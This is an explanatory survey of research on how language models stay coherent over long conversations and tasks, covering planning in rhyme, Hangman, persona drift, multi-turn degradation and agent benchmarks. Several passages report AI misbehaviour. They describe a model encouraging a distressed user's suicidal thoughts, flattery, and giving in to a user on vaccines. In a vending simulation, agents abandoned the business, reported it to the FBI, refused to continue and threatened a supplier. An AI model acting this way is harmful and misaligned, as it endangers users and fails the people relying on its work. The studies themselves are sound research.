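In one test, the researchers prompted a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On a set of 50 such questions, random swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. When a swap failed, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the method may have missed part of the representation. The second explanation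 is likely in some cases because the method covers only single tokens.

In another experiment, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced its internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The passage's language evidently affects the output by at least two routes, and the edit changed only one of them.

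They also suppressed the ten most active word directions at each position, across a range of layers. At the strongest setting, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether sentences were grammatical, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. On ordinary documents, the edited model kept writing fluently, but where a prediction depended on working out what the text was about, it produced something plausible and generic.

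That comes close to the system Bender and colleagues described, but the researchers had to damage the model to produce it. The result supports them on one point, since fluent wording evidently doesn't require much of what the rest of the model does. It also suggests that the undamaged model's text depended on a representation of what the text was about. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how people see Claude. Outside researchers can't repeat experiments on models whose parameters are secret, though the company says it has made readings from open models available. Anthropic's shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (July 6, 2026), compares these representations to the thoughts a person can report. The full study takes no position on whether the model has experiences.

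### Preparing words in advance

A representation of the situation helps a model stay consistent with earlier text. Some kinds of coherence also require preparing for what comes later, as when a comic sets up a punchline. Probes can often predict tokens beyond the next one from a model's internal activity, but this has two possible explanations.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why a model's internal state contains information useful for later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help predict the current next token because it will help with later ones. Breadcrumbs are by-products of predicting the next token that also help later. For example, a representation of France helps a model predict the word after "The Eiffel Tower is in", and will still help ten tokens later when the text turns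 to the food.

To separate the two, Wu and colleagues changed how a model learns. If ℓ_j is the loss at token j and θ_i stands for the parameters as the model uses them at token i, ordinary training follows the gradient

Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∇_{θ_i} ℓ_j.

The terms with j > i adjust the calculation at one token so that the model does better at later ones. "Myopic" training leaves these terms out, so the model can use breadcrumbs but can't learn to prepare anything for later tokens. The first test was an artificial task that was too hard to do in one step but easy if the network did part of the work at each of the ten previous steps. The ordinary network learned to do this, while the myopic one did little better than always answering zero.

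On ordinary text, the difference was small. A GPT-2 with normal training reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic version reached 3.40, and a version that could see only the current token reached 5.33. Seeing earlier tokens lowered the loss by 2.05, and the myopic version achieved about 94% of that reduction without any preparation. The gap widened in larger models, the biggest of which had 2.8 billion parameters. All the training texts were 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't have detected preparation for anything further away.

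Preparation is easier to see in rhyme, because a poet who reaches the end of a line without a rhyme in mind is usually stuck. In a March 2025 study, Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote "His".

The researchers then suppressed the features for "rabbit", which led the model towards "habit" and also changed the words before it, since "like a" suits an animal better than a habit. Edits to the planned word had an effect only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the next line ended in that word 70% of the time. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

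This looks more like pre-caching than breadcrumbs, because "rabbit" contributes little to predicting "His". It is also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "haphazardly". But the team found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined. Their tool may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may often write without planning ahead.

Other researchers have since looked for this kind of planning in open models, with mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) divides planning into a forward part, in which the model represents the rhyme at the end of the first line, and a backward part, in which the words of the second line lead up to it. It reports evidence of both across 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

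*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only the forward part in Qwen-3, a family of open models. In versions with 8 billion to 14 billion parameters, changing the model's activity changed the rhyme. The researchers then removed the last word from the lines written under this influence and let the same model finish them without interference. It returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words before the rhyme had evidently done little to prepare for the new one. The figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used only examples in which the models had originally rhymed successfully.

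*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?*, which appears to be an earlier version of that study, counts something as planning only if one representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models met this standard one word ahead. A feature for "accountant" made them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changed the article. So at least some models select a noun before its article, a possibility that the "an apple" calculation had left open. On couplets, the paper concludes that "even large models seldom plan far ahead".

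Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as planning. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes a position where a probe can read the coming rhyme from one where replacing the activity makes the line end in a different rhyme. Researchers who accept a readable rhyme as planning will find more of it than those who require a change in the output. The Claude models are also probably much larger than the open ones, and several of these studies found that planning increased with size.

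The later Anthropic study found backward planning in a Claude model as well. After a first line ending in "night", the model's activity indicated "fight", and it wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in that activity, the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", as expected if the model was writing towards its ending.

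### How far ahead the evidence reaches

In all these experiments, the planned word came within the next line. The line about the rabbit has seven words and the line about the fight has six, so the planned word was around ten tokens away. A conversation of two hundred messages can easily run to fifty thousand tokens.

The design of a transformer doesn't explain this limit. Later tokens can draw on the activity at a line break for as long as the line break stays in the context window, so a plan made there could in principle last for the whole conversation. Researchers may have missed longer plans because they looked at rhymes, which are single words and so easy for their methods to find. An intention to mention the deposit once the customer has chosen a flat isn't tied to a single word in such an obvious way.

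Even so, planning within a line is weak evidence of planning across a conversation. The first line of a couplet fixes the sound that the second must end on, and the model reaches that ending without interruption. In a conversation, the user writes half the messages. About twenty of them would come before message forty, and the model would need to revise its plan for that message whenever one of them made the plan pointless. None of the rhyme experiments tested revision over several turns. The nearest evidence is the detour test on Othello-GPT, where models of the same design passed or failed depending on their training.

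Long conversations may need less planning than they seem to. When Lena's chatbot added that the shopping list contained no nuts, it only had to connect the list with her first message, which was still in its context window. It didn't have to prepare the remark four messages earlier. Much of the apparent foresight in a long exchange could come from using earlier messages in this way, so evidence that models keep track of a situation matters more for consistency than evidence that they plan.

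Looking back at the conversation is not enough to pursue a goal that nobody has written down. A model that leads a student towards an idea over twenty messages has to keep track of that idea while they discuss other things. It could do this internally, though none of these studies has shown it over that distance. It could also write "next, ask her about friction" in its written reasoning or in a file, and then it would only need to read the note to continue the plan at message twenty.

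## How coherence holds up over long conversations

A model on its own keeps no record of a chat. A fact, promise, instruction or character can last through two hundred messages either because the transcript contains it or because the model works it out again at every turn and gets the same result.

### An object that nobody chose

In twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it with yes-or-no questions. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a person playing against a chatbot that is supposed to think of the object. Suppose the person gives up after fifteen questions and the chatbot names a violin, which fits all its answers. The person then regenerates that reply, and this time the chatbot names a guitar, which fits just as well. A player who had chosen a violin at the start would have named it both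 times.

Each version of the conversation is coherent. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the chatbot never chose an object and only generated answers that agreed with its earlier ones. They say the objects that still fit are in "superposition", a probability distribution that each answer narrows. If the final probabilities are 0.5 for a violin, 0.3 for a guitar and 0.2 for a cello, two attempts at the last reply have a 1 − (0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) = 62% chance of naming different objects. Naming the same object twice would be much weaker evidence, because the questions may have left only one likely answer.

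*Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which turns the game into a classroom exercise, compares it to the "surprise version" that the physicist John Archibald Wheeler described, in which the people answering agree in advance not to choose a word. They only have to make sure that some word still fits all the answers. The guesser can't tell the difference, so even among people, a coherent series of answers doesn't prove that anyone had something in mind.

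Playing this way still requires a lot of consistency. After fifteen questions, few objects fit all the earlier answers, and one careless answer can rule out the rest. A program that considered only the latest question would soon contradict itself, for example by saying that the object is alive and also made of brass.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version of the test in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the other player guesses its letters. Four open models hosted the game, and after four turns the researchers made several copies of each conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the word was a particular candidate, either the revealed word or one of four alternatives that fitted the letters so far. The model passed if it accepted its own word and rejected the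 rest. In a second game, the model played a patient with a hidden illness for a medical student to diagnose. Each model played each game fifty times under each condition.

| What the model could see | Consistent in Hangman | Consistent in the diagnosis game |
|---|---|---|
| Only the public conversation | 2% to 12% | 2% to 26% |
| The conversation and all its earlier hidden reasoning | 82% to 98% | 16% to 82% |
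| The conversation and a short private note, updated every turn | 76% to 100% | 18% to 96% |

All four models reason before they answer and could choose a word as they do. But chat software normally discards this reasoning after each reply, so the choice is lost by the next turn. Shanahan and colleagues suggested in a footnote that a hidden monologue would solve the problem, and in Hangman it nearly did. A private note did about as well and took roughly a tenth of the space. The wide range in the diagnosis game is partly due to one model, Qwen3 32B, which often revealed the illness.

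Baldelli and colleagues also offer a proof that a system that sees only the public conversation can't keep its word open and stay consistent. Suppose the letters so far fit both "jazz" and "fuzz", and the player guesses J. A host whose word is "jazz" must accept the letter, and a host whose word is "fuzz" must reject it. But the probabilities of the system's possible replies y,

π(y | H, x),

depend only on the conversation so far, H, and the new guess, x. These are the same in both cases, so the system can't give the right reply in both.

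The proof applies to a system that might have either secret. It doesn't rule out a system that always chooses "jazz", because its parameters would store the choice. Nor does it rule out one that derives its word from the exact wording of the player's first message. A transformer could in principle do this, since it computes the same internal activity for that message every time the software sends it. The low scores show that these four models seldom did, which is a weaker claim than the paper's title suggests, that no language model could.

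### One model, many characters

Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's character to the object in a game of twenty questions where the answerer hasn't chosen one in advance. The model's text at first suits a range of possible characters, and the conversation narrows the range. They also compare this to improvised theatre, where a performer works out who the character is while playing the scene.

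This picture comes from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by a writer who uses the name janus. According to the essay, a language model is a rule for continuing text. The rule can produce characters with all sorts of goals without having any itself, just as the laws of physics have no goals but govern people who do. Janus calls the rule a simulator and the characters simulacra. Scott Alexander writes on his blog Astral Codex Ten that earlier writers on AI safety had discussed agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions, and that janus argued models like GPT-3 were none of these.

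On the simulator view, as on the parrot description, language models have no communicative intent. Shanahan and colleagues say that a chatbot is role-play "all the way down", with no authentic voice behind the characters and no beliefs or intentions in a literal sense. But their view predicts much more coherence than the parrot description does. To continue a conversation as a careful accountant, a model has to produce what a careful accountant would write after everything so far, including a mistake in the second message.

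It also explains errors differently. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, and which names France as the champions. France had won in 2018, so a well-informed person would have given the same answer before the 2022 final. Similarly, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot declared its love for a user in February 2023, it was continuing a kind of story common in novels and films.

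The view that a chatbot plays characters can explain almost any behavior. If the chatbot stays polite for two hundred messages, it is playing a polite character, and if it turns abusive at message ninety, it has switched to another one. The view becomes testable only when someone specifies which changes of character to expect and when. Shanahan and colleagues take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally. They also discuss mainly pretrained models, and companies have since trained models extensively to make one particular character the default.

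Another objection to the word "role-play" is that it suggests the performance is less than the real thing. An actor can play a surgeon without being able to operate, but a model playing a good tax adviser has to give correct tax advice. Shanahan and colleagues partly accept this, writing that once a chatbot can send emails, it begins to matter less whether it is acting for itself or playing a character who acts for itself.

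### Measuring the drift

Companies usually give a chatbot its character and rules in a standing instruction at the start of the conversation. In 2024, Kenneth Li, who had led the original Othello-GPT study, and other researchers tested how long chatbots keep following such instructions. They gave two chatbots different instructions, let them talk to each other, and checked at intervals whether each still followed its own. GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, both now very old, drifted noticeably within eight rounds. The researchers thought this happened because the models gave less and less weight to the opening instruction as the conversation grew.

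Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the internal activity of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and averaged its activity for every role. They also averaged its activity when it answered as itself. The difference gives a direction,

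v = a − (r₁ + r₂ + ... + r_n)/n,

where a is the average for the default assistant and r₁ to r_n are the averages for the roles the model fully adopted. Lu and colleagues call v the Assistant Axis. The further a reply's activity lies along it, the more the model is behaving like its usual self.

They then generated conversations of up to fifteen turns, a hundred in each of four areas, with another model playing the user. All three models stayed close to their usual character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved well away from it when the user was in emotional difficulty or pressed them about their own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

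The model's position on the axis seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, which doesn't quite fit the idea of "drift" as a character wearing away over time. From the content of the user's latest message alone, the researchers could predict fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (an R² between 0.53 and 0.77), but they could hardly predict how far it would move from the previous reply (about 0.10). Changing the subject from loneliness to a spreadsheet might therefore bring the usual character back, even late in the conversation. The effects of the latest message and the earlier conversation can't be fully separated, though, because what a user writes at turn twelve depends on the first eleven turns.

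The axis also passes the test of causal intervention. When the researchers pushed Qwen's activity away from the assistant end and told it to be an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Without the push, it gave its real origin at Alibaba. Pushing further often produced mystical, theatrical prose. To hold a model in place, they corrected its activity h whenever it fell below a floor τ:

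h′ = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

Here h · v is the position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1. If the position is 3 and the floor is 5, the formula adds 2v to raise the position to 5. If the position is already above 5, nothing changes. On prompts that ask a model to play someone willing to help with harmful requests, applying the formula reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their performance on four tests of ability.

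These models have a default character that they can leave and return to, and it depends partly on a single direction in their internal activity. The "stochastic parrot" description leaves this out. One direction captures only part of a character, however. For example, the "angel" and "demon" roles are about equally far from the assistant along this direction, but models playing a demon gave more harmful replies.

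Newer models also behave differently once a conversation is under way. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had 16 of them, including GPT-6 Astra, write replies at each turn of real conversations, and checked the replies for habits such as flattery. The best, Grok 4.7, failed at least one check in 39% of conversations, compared with 32% of opening messages. Each check in the longer test covers several replies, which gives more chances to fail, so the higher rate doesn't prove that the model's behavior got worse. The changes in ranking are more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 came sixth on opening messages but fourteenth on whole conversations, mainly because it flattered users and wrote as if it were human far more often.

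### Two models and no user

A human user does a lot to keep a conversation on course by asking for things, objecting and changing the subject. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports that when two copies of a model talked with no task and no person involved, they nearly always turned to philosophy and the nature of their own consciousness. By thirty turns, most conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 had reached gratitude and cosmic unity, often with phrases in Sanskrit, strings of emoji or messages that were almost empty.

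If chance alone had guided these conversations, they should have ended in many different places. Instead, many took the same path, which suggests a stable tendency in the model. But the exchanges became more uniform and had less and less content, so this stability is different from the coherence people want from a conversation, in which each turn adds something.

One possible explanation is feedback. Lu and colleagues found that a reply's character depends heavily on the message before it. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the message it answers, the tone would be about seventeen times as strong after thirty turns (1.1³⁰). A person in the conversation would interrupt this with their next practical request, such as asking for a packing list. The models Lu and colleagues studied also became mystical when pushed far from the assistant end of the axis. This may be relevant, but those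 were other companies' models, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

The same feedback could have contributed to the drift in Kenneth Li's 2024 experiment, which also used pairs of chatbots. A shared task doesn't always prevent the problem, since pairs of GPT-5.2 also got worse at matching baskets.

### A request that arrives in pieces

The best-known measurements of multi-turn conversation test whether a model can do a task when the user explains it bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 requests that models usually handle well and split each into pieces. In one, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight with his sister, and later adds that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

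A model that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say three hours. With the melting, Jay gains only 12 snowballs an hour, so the correct answer is five hours. The model then has to abandon an answer it has already given and perhaps explained at length.

Laban and colleagues simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The six kinds of task included writing code, querying a database and summarizing documents. Each request was split into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini played the user, revealing at most one piece per turn. A conversation stopped as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so models often had several chances. Even so, their scores averaged 39% lower than when they received the original request in one message. Putting all the pieces into one message lowered scores by only about 5%, so splitting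 the request had not removed much information.

The researchers ran every request ten times and separated two kinds of loss. A model's aptitude on a request is its 90th-percentile score, or roughly how well it does on a good run. Its unreliability is the gap between good and bad runs:

U = (90th-percentile score) − (10th-percentile score).

Aptitude fell by 16%, and unreliability rose by 112%. On the same request, a good run and a bad run typically differed by about 50 points out of 100. The models could still do most of the tasks, but whether they did depended much more on chance. Removing the randomness from sampling helped little when the request came in pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability fell only to about 30 points, compared with 2.8 when the request came in one message.

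The most important result for long-horizon coherence may be that models became unreliable even in short conversations. In a smaller test, this happened to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini when a request was split into just two pieces, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. So the cause can't be that the models forgot something from far back. The researchers point to the models answering too early, based on assumptions they then kept.

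Two further versions of the test support this explanation. In one, the user repeated all the pieces in a final message. In the other, the user repeated the earlier pieces at every turn. The scores are averages over four of the tasks:

| How the model received the request | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The original, in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
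| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then all of them again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per turn, repeating the earlier ones each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The last message contains everything the model needs in both the second and fourth rows, but scores are 14 to 18 points lower in the fourth. The difference is the conversation that came before, including the model's own wrong answers. A bad guess persists because it is in the transcript, unlike the Hangman word, which was lost because it was never written there.

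The experiment did not test people for comparison. A person who heard only "How long before Jay's ready?" would most likely ask for details, and Shaikh and colleagues found, by counting clarifying questions, that chatbots seldom do. But people also stick to first guesses, and the study did not measure how much. The simulated user was also unusually cooperative. It never changed its request and always supplied all the information eventually, so Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse.

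Newer models have improved a little. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the tests with these models and found a loss of 33% instead of 39%. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models did worse on questions that came in pieces, whichever method they used to retrieve relevant documents. Llama 3.3 70B was 5.1 points ahead of a Gemma model on complete questions but about level with it on split ones.

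Training seems to help more. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and for holding back when a question couldn't yet be answered. Models trained this way did much better than the originals on every task. This suggests that getting lost is largely a habit, which developers may have encouraged by training models on complete requests and scoring one reply at a time.

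Scores fall similarly in real conversations, though the drop is harder to interpret. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on series of questions from real patients. GPT-5 scored 75.2 out of 100 on first questions and 59.0 on follow-ups, and GPT-4o went from 58.2 to 50.2. The follow-ups may simply have been more difficult. Testing this would require putting everything the patient had written into a single message, as Laban and colleagues did with their pieces.

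### Facts that change over many sessions

Other tests measure whether a model can use what a user mentioned weeks earlier. In LoCoMo, from 2024, models answer questions about what happened and when in conversations of about 300 turns, spread over as many as 35 sessions. They did much worse than people, especially on the order of events. LongMemEval, from the same year, tests models on facts about a user that appear in a long history of chats with an assistant. Some of the facts change along the way. Accuracy was about 30% lower than when models were given only the relevant parts of the history. Models have improved a lot since then, and LoCoMo's conversations, at about 9,000 tokens each, now fill only a small part of a context window.

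In recent failures, the model has often found the relevant fact but used it incorrectly. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) describes how Grok 4.5, when recommending flowers to a cat owner, left out lilies because they are poisonous to cats but suggested other flowers that are poisonous to them too. After a user revised a price several times, Gemini 3.1 Pro eventually gave an old figure that was still in its own earlier replies. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better at this. On the part of the test that includes changing values, scores ranged from 19.6% to 90.0%, so models vary widely in how well they keep track of changes.

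Gemini made the same kind of mistake people make when they type an old password after changing it. Psychologists call this proactive interference, when earlier learning gets in the way of later learning. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) includes a task that would reveal it. Participants read a series of sentences about where various people live, some of whom move, and after every two sentences they are asked for someone's current city. Tasks like this compare people and models more fairly than a chat does, because both read the same sentences and answer the same questions.

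When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software may replace the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. This doesn't always make a model worse at using earlier evidence. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested multimodal assistants, which handle both images and text, early in a conversation, deep into it, and after compaction. GPT-5 answered 76 of 100 questions correctly at all three points, sometimes with the help of a search tool. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model, did much better after compaction than just before it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse. A summary adds no information, so missing information can't fully explain the small model's trouble before compaction. More likely, the long transcript made the information harder to use.

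### Whether it is the same interlocutor

All these tests measure one thing at a time. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) argues that they miss what matters most, which is whether a user is dealing with the same interlocutor throughout. It lists five requirements: the system must remember what is important, keep to its goals, correct its own errors, keep its views and manner consistent, and stay within its role.

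One of his examples concerns a user with favism, an inherited condition that makes certain drugs dangerous. The assistant suggests aspirin for pain when urinating. When the user objects, it suggests nitrofurantoin, an antibiotic with the same kind of risk. It drops the aspirin but doesn't apply the reason for the objection to the next drug, much as Grok dropped only the lilies. In another example, an assistant states that vaccines don't cause autism, but three turns later, after the user disagrees, it says that there are debates.

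The Narrative Continuity Test is so far a set of criteria, and Natangelo reports no experiment and sets no pass mark. He predicts that larger models and longer context windows will not be enough for continuity, because a model that starts from scratch with each call has nothing to hold memory, goals and character together. He compares this to Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder in which patients speak fluently but can't retain new experiences, and often fill the gaps with invented ones. He limits the comparison to function and makes no claim about what a model experiences.

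Hangman fits this diagnosis well. The models behaved as if they had a word in mind, but nothing that could have been the word carried over from one turn to the next. Giving them a private note of under a hundred tokens largely fixed the problem. Natangelo would call that "theatrical memory", because software puts the note back in front of the model and the model itself retains nothing. The question is therefore partly one of definition. A doctor who rereads a patient's file before each visit also depends on notes, and the patient cares whether the prescription takes their favism into account.

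The vaccine example has a different cause. The assistant's earlier statement is still in the transcript, so the model hasn't lost any information. Natangelo himself attributes the problem partly to training on human approval, which can reward agreeing with the user. That is a reason to change the training, as the work on requests given in pieces did with some success. It doesn't show that a model without a persistent state must give in to the user.

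His standard is also very high. A system must meet all five requirements together, and he counts strength in only some of them as "fragmented competence" rather than partial continuity. Many people would fail this standard, because they forget a friend's allergy, soften their opinions in company and repeat mistakes they have just admitted. People can even lose track of their own choices. In a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants saw two photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenters sometimes swapped the photographs by sleight of hand before asking participants to explain their choice. Most participants didn't notice, and many explained why they preferred the face they had turned down.

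This resembles the chatbot that first names a violin and then a guitar, since in both cases the explanation fits what is available at the moment rather than an earlier choice. But the participants had made a choice, and the experimenters had to trick them into losing track of it, whereas the chatbot probably hadn't made one. Such tests are reason to put little trust in a chatbot's remarks about what it was thinking earlier in a conversation, unless its reasoning or a note recorded those thoughts.

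A chatbot does have some lasting state, because its parameters stay the same from one conversation to the next. They hold the default character that Lu and colleagues measured, along with whatever leads two copies of Claude to drift towards talk of cosmic unity. This state is far more stable than a mood or a resolution, but it is the same for every user. If Lena comes back next month, the chatbot will probably greet her in the same way, whether or not it still has a record of her brother's allergy.

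## How coherence holds up over long tasks, and what the surrounding software contributes

A long task ends in something people can check, such as a program that runs or a business that has made money. A model that loses track of what it was doing will usually get a bad result, however sensible each of its messages sounds. But a bad result can also happen because the model lacked a skill, and a good result may depend heavily on the software around the model or the person supervising it.

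### Tasks measured in human time

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take skilled people. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete half the time. METR hires professionals to do the tasks, runs each model several times on every task, and fits a curve to the results. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve depends on the logarithm of the task's length, so it can be written as

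P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes people, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long the model works on it. On tasks they complete, models are typically several times faster than people. METR also excludes tasks that are long only because they contain many separate parts. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task, debugging a complex system, requires long-horizon coherence because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

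METR's time-horizon estimates rose from under four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, to about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of "at least" sixteen hours. METR warns that measurements above sixteen hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so this figure is better read as a lower limit. The shorter horizons are also rough. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its values for recent models by up to 20%.

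A longer horizon doesn't necessarily mean that a model stays coherent for longer. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it failed mainly by losing coherence partway through, most of these tasks should have had mixed results. If each of six runs had an even chance of success, all six would have the same result only about 3% of the time. So a good part of the horizon reflects which tasks a model can do at all.

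METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks. Other tests suggest that current models often complete most of a long software task but not all of it. In Android Developers' *Android Bench 2.0*, Claude Opus 5.5 fully solved 32.7% of 30 long tasks (interval 18.7% to 47.3%), though its runs got 84.7% of the way to a solution on average. SlopCodeBench, whose results Snorkel AI publishes, tests a program at successive checkpoints. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 71% on its core requirements but 14% under its strictest scoring.

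### Errors that breed errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates length from difficulty by using a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives one or more of the words and has to add their numbers to a running total. If "apple" is 12, "table" is −40 and "river" is 7, then the correct answers to "apple", "table" and "river" in turn are 12, −28 and −21. The task requires no planning and no knowledge from outside the prompt.

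All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But when models had to answer immediately, even the best one tested, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing fifteen turns without a mistake. Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on, so the chance of finishing without a mistake didn't follow the formula pⁿ, which assumes that accuracy per turn, p, stays constant over n turns.

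This decline might happen because the growing transcript makes information harder to use, or because the model's earlier mistakes lead to new ones. Sinha and colleagues separated the two causes by rewriting the transcript. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect after a hundred turns of correct answers. When the researchers replaced some of those answers with wrong ones, accuracy on the next turn fell, and more errors made it fall further. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models were just as prone to it.

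This is some of the best evidence for the parrot description in long tasks. The instructions and the list of numbers were the same in every version, so a system that simply carried out the task would have been unaffected by mistakes in the transcript. The models made more mistakes when the transcript was full of them, as would be expected of a system that continues whatever kind of text it is given. Sinha and colleagues explain the result in much the same way, saying that the models were producing a likely continuation of their context.

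But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the transcript was wrong. Training with rewards for correct answers may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. For models that didn't reason, removing old turns from the transcript also helped, but asking them to check their answers helped only partly.

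Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, both very large models, couldn't reliably add more than six numbers at once. With it, and with at least 80% accuracy, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have to make fewer than about one mistake in 9,700 steps to reach that accuracy.

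A pocket calculator can do better on this task than any of these models, so the result isn't evidence of understanding. It does show that unreliable execution was a feature of particular models and ways of running them, not of next-token prediction in general. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including one in which models shop on a simulated website.

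### Running a vending machine

Running a business requires decisions whose effects last for weeks. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The model finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders stock by email, sets prices, and instructs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula determines what customers buy. The harness shows the model only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but gives it a scratchpad and two databases for notes. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and usually uses about 25 million tokens.

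Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run, it sold nothing and ended with $476. Every model had runs that collapsed, and many of these collapses began the same way. A model ordered stock and received an email with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, it told the second agent to fill the machine, but the goods hadn't arrived yet, so the agent reported an error.

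In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure instead of checking again in the afternoon, as a person would have. When the $2 daily fee continued, the model reported it to the FBI as a cybercrime. The harness kept sending the same reminder to continue, and the model replied that the business no longer existed, at one point citing the laws of physics. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay it more than $30,000 for goods that the supplier had in fact delivered. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing the use of its tools instead of calling them.

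These runs were coherent in one sense, since each message followed naturally from the last, but the messages lost their connection to the state of the business. This is consistent with self-conditioning, because an increasingly desperate transcript makes another desperate message more likely, but Backlund and Petersson didn't test this by rewriting the transcripts. Some runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped selling and wrote hundreds of messages of complaints and stories about itself, then noticed the date on a delivery email and went back to selling.

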